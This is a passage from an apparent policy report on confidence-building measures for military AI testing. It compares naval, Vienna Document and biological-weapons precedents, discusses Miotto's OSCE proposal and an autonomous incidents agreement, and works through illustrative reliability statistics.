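| Vienna Document | Mostly | Yes, but Russia stayed away in 2022 | Not once Russia meant to attack |
| Biological weapons returns | Rarely | Yes, but seldom about the returns | The main fear is a deliberate breach |
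| Openness about AI testing | Rarely | Not between rivals | In early warning, but less so in targeting |

Four cases are too few to establish which condition matters most, but the American and Chinese case shows that visible behaviour is not enough by itself. Horowitz and Scharre note that a simple, visible rule can still limit the harm when relations break down, as in the fighting between India and China in the Himalayas in 2020. Earlier agreements did not prevent the clashes, but soldiers on both sides generally avoided using firearms, as those agreements required, which probably reduced the number of deaths.

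AI testing does worst on visibility. The crew of another ship can see when a vessel breaks the rules, but an army can skip its final trials without other states seeing. Outsiders may notice a few signs, such as a shrinking test staff, a drone that strays over a border or a trial on a public range. In this respect AI testing is more like biological research than conduct at sea, and the record of the biological returns is less encouraging than that of the naval rules.

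Because each navy could see how the other behaved, it could also retaliate quickly. An American captain who cut across a Soviet ship's path could expect the same treatment a day later, so captains had an immediate reason to show restraint. An army that learns its rival tests AI poorly has no comparable way to retaliate. It could cut its own testing, but that would mainly endanger its own soldiers.

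Regular meetings are the condition governments could most easily create. In the Feakes poll, 77 per cent of the officials saw value in discussing the biological returns together, which the treaty does not provide for. Test engineers from two rival armies could meet once a year, each bringing an account of one failure in a retired system and how testers missed it. Like the naval officers before them, they would share a professional subject and have little reason to make speeches. Unlike the officers, they would have no film of the other side's conduct to argue over, so they would rely much more on each other's honesty.

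Rivals are most likely to fear the same accident in nuclear early warning, and least likely to in targeting. An arrangement between them is therefore most likely to work for early warning, although they are also most secretive about it.

### Adapting the Vienna Document to AI

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes that states borrow from the Vienna Document for AI. Miotto works at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the conference that produced the document. Because of the war in Ukraine, he does not expect states to amend it soon, and instead suggests voluntary measures, which countries outside Europe could also adopt.

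Miotto considers it unlikely that states will let others inspect their AI software or will publish its limitations, since this could reveal military weaknesses. He adds that experts are still unsure how to test such software. He therefore argues that states should concentrate on the hardware that carries the software, and on their budgets, research and doctrine. He cites as a precedent 16 voluntary cyber security measures that OSCE states adopted between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges of information on doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities.

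This is a realistic view of what governments would accept, but it gives up most of the purpose of testing transparency. Miotto gives the example of a state that flies reconnaissance drones with AI navigation along its border, and argues that its neighbours may care more about why the drones are there than about whether the software works. That is true if they fear an attack. But if a drone strays 20 kilometres into their airspace, they will want to know how often its navigation fails, which they cannot learn from a statement of doctrine.

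The Vienna Document also provides for demonstrations of new types of major weapons, and Miotto thinks that states might accept something similar for hardware with AI on board. Visitors would learn what the equipment looks like and roughly what it is for, but little about its reliability. After watching a drone make 20 flights without an error, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate was below about 14 per cent in the weather and on the route the host had chosen.

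Two other parts of the document seem more useful for AI: the 48-hour procedure that Ukraine used in 2022, and a provision under which a state reports and explains hazardous military incidents. States could agree that both cover drones and other autonomous systems, without defining AI or revealing any software. A neighbour could then ask whether a stray drone had malfunctioned, whether its operators had tested it for that area, and what they had changed since. Miotto's proposal would leave out some of the most dangerous uses of AI, those in warships and nuclear command systems, because the Vienna Document does not cover them.

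### An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper uses the 1972 agreement as the model for an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would agree on how their uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave when these meet in disputed areas. States could also tell each other about planned deployments there and set up a military channel for questions, possibly with a hotline. Chinese Senior Colonel Zhou Bo drew on the same precedent in 2020 when he called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI.

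The proposal gets around the problem that outsiders cannot read an autonomous boat's code. Other crews can see whether the boat keeps its distance, so each encounter serves as a small test. If a rival's boats met other ships 500 times in a year and never broke the distance rule, observers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the boats break it in fewer than about 0.6 per cent of such encounters. This assumes that the encounters are independent and that next year's resemble them. A military that expected its boats to be watched would also have a reason to test them on those rules beforehand.

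Horowitz and Scharre want rules that states gain nothing by breaking. They discuss a "shoot-second" rule, under which an autonomous ship fires only if somebody fires on it. If every state adopted the rule, no autonomous ship should ever start a fight. But that depends on the ships recognising an attack correctly. Suppose that boats from two countries meet 5,000 times a year, and that each boat has a one in 10,000 chance per encounter of mistaking a flare or a loud noise for gunfire. There are then 10,000 chances a year for a mistake, and the probability of at least one is

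1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent

The other boat would then have a real attack to respond to. The figures are invented, but they show that such a rule needs very reliable sensors, a waiting period or a human who can stop the exchange. An agreement could require states to share with each other their test criteria for recognising an attack, which would be a narrow and well-justified form of testing transparency.

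Rules also fail when following them puts a weapon at a serious disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. Under the older law of the sea, a warship had to stop a merchant vessel and look after its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be lost, so commanders stopped complying. If autonomous boats had to broadcast their position and degree of autonomy, their operators might face the same choice once a war seemed close.

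The record of the United States and China is the strongest reason for doubt. If their pilots break the existing rules on purpose, a new agreement will not make their drones operate more safely. Both sides might even take more risks with drones, because no pilot would be on board to die. An agreement could still help states distinguish malfunctions from policy. If an uncrewed boat broke the rules in every encounter near one island, that would suggest it was under orders, while a single violation in 500 encounters, in fog, would suggest a fault. The agreement would not cover early-warning software, command support or systems that never leave a headquarters, because they have no encounters at sea.

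### Has anyone measured the effect on military AI?

No published study appears to have measured whether openness about testing makes military AI more reliable. The argument for openness relies on theory, experiments with students, and precedents that mostly concern ships, troops and laboratories.

Such a study would be difficult even for a researcher with access to secret data. Armies that already test well may be more willing to publish, so a simple comparison between open and secretive countries would overstate the effect of openness. Well-tested systems also have low failure rates, which makes differences in those rates hard to detect. A researcher would need about 2,300 comparable uses before the change and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Developers would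 probably have updated the model several times in between.

Openness can also raise the number of recorded failures without making any system worse, because people who must report errors start looking for them. A researcher would need a measure that did not depend on the army's willingness to report, such as repeated trials by the same independent team.

The best opportunity to study the effect of transparency may be inside one country. If Congress creates the repository of failures and near misses that the Senate committee approved in June 2026, auditors could use it to compare American programmes whose test criteria were public with similar ones whose criteria were secret. They would learn whether publishing test criteria changes how an army treats its own systems, but not whether it changes how a rival treats its systems, because the rival's failure records would stay secret.
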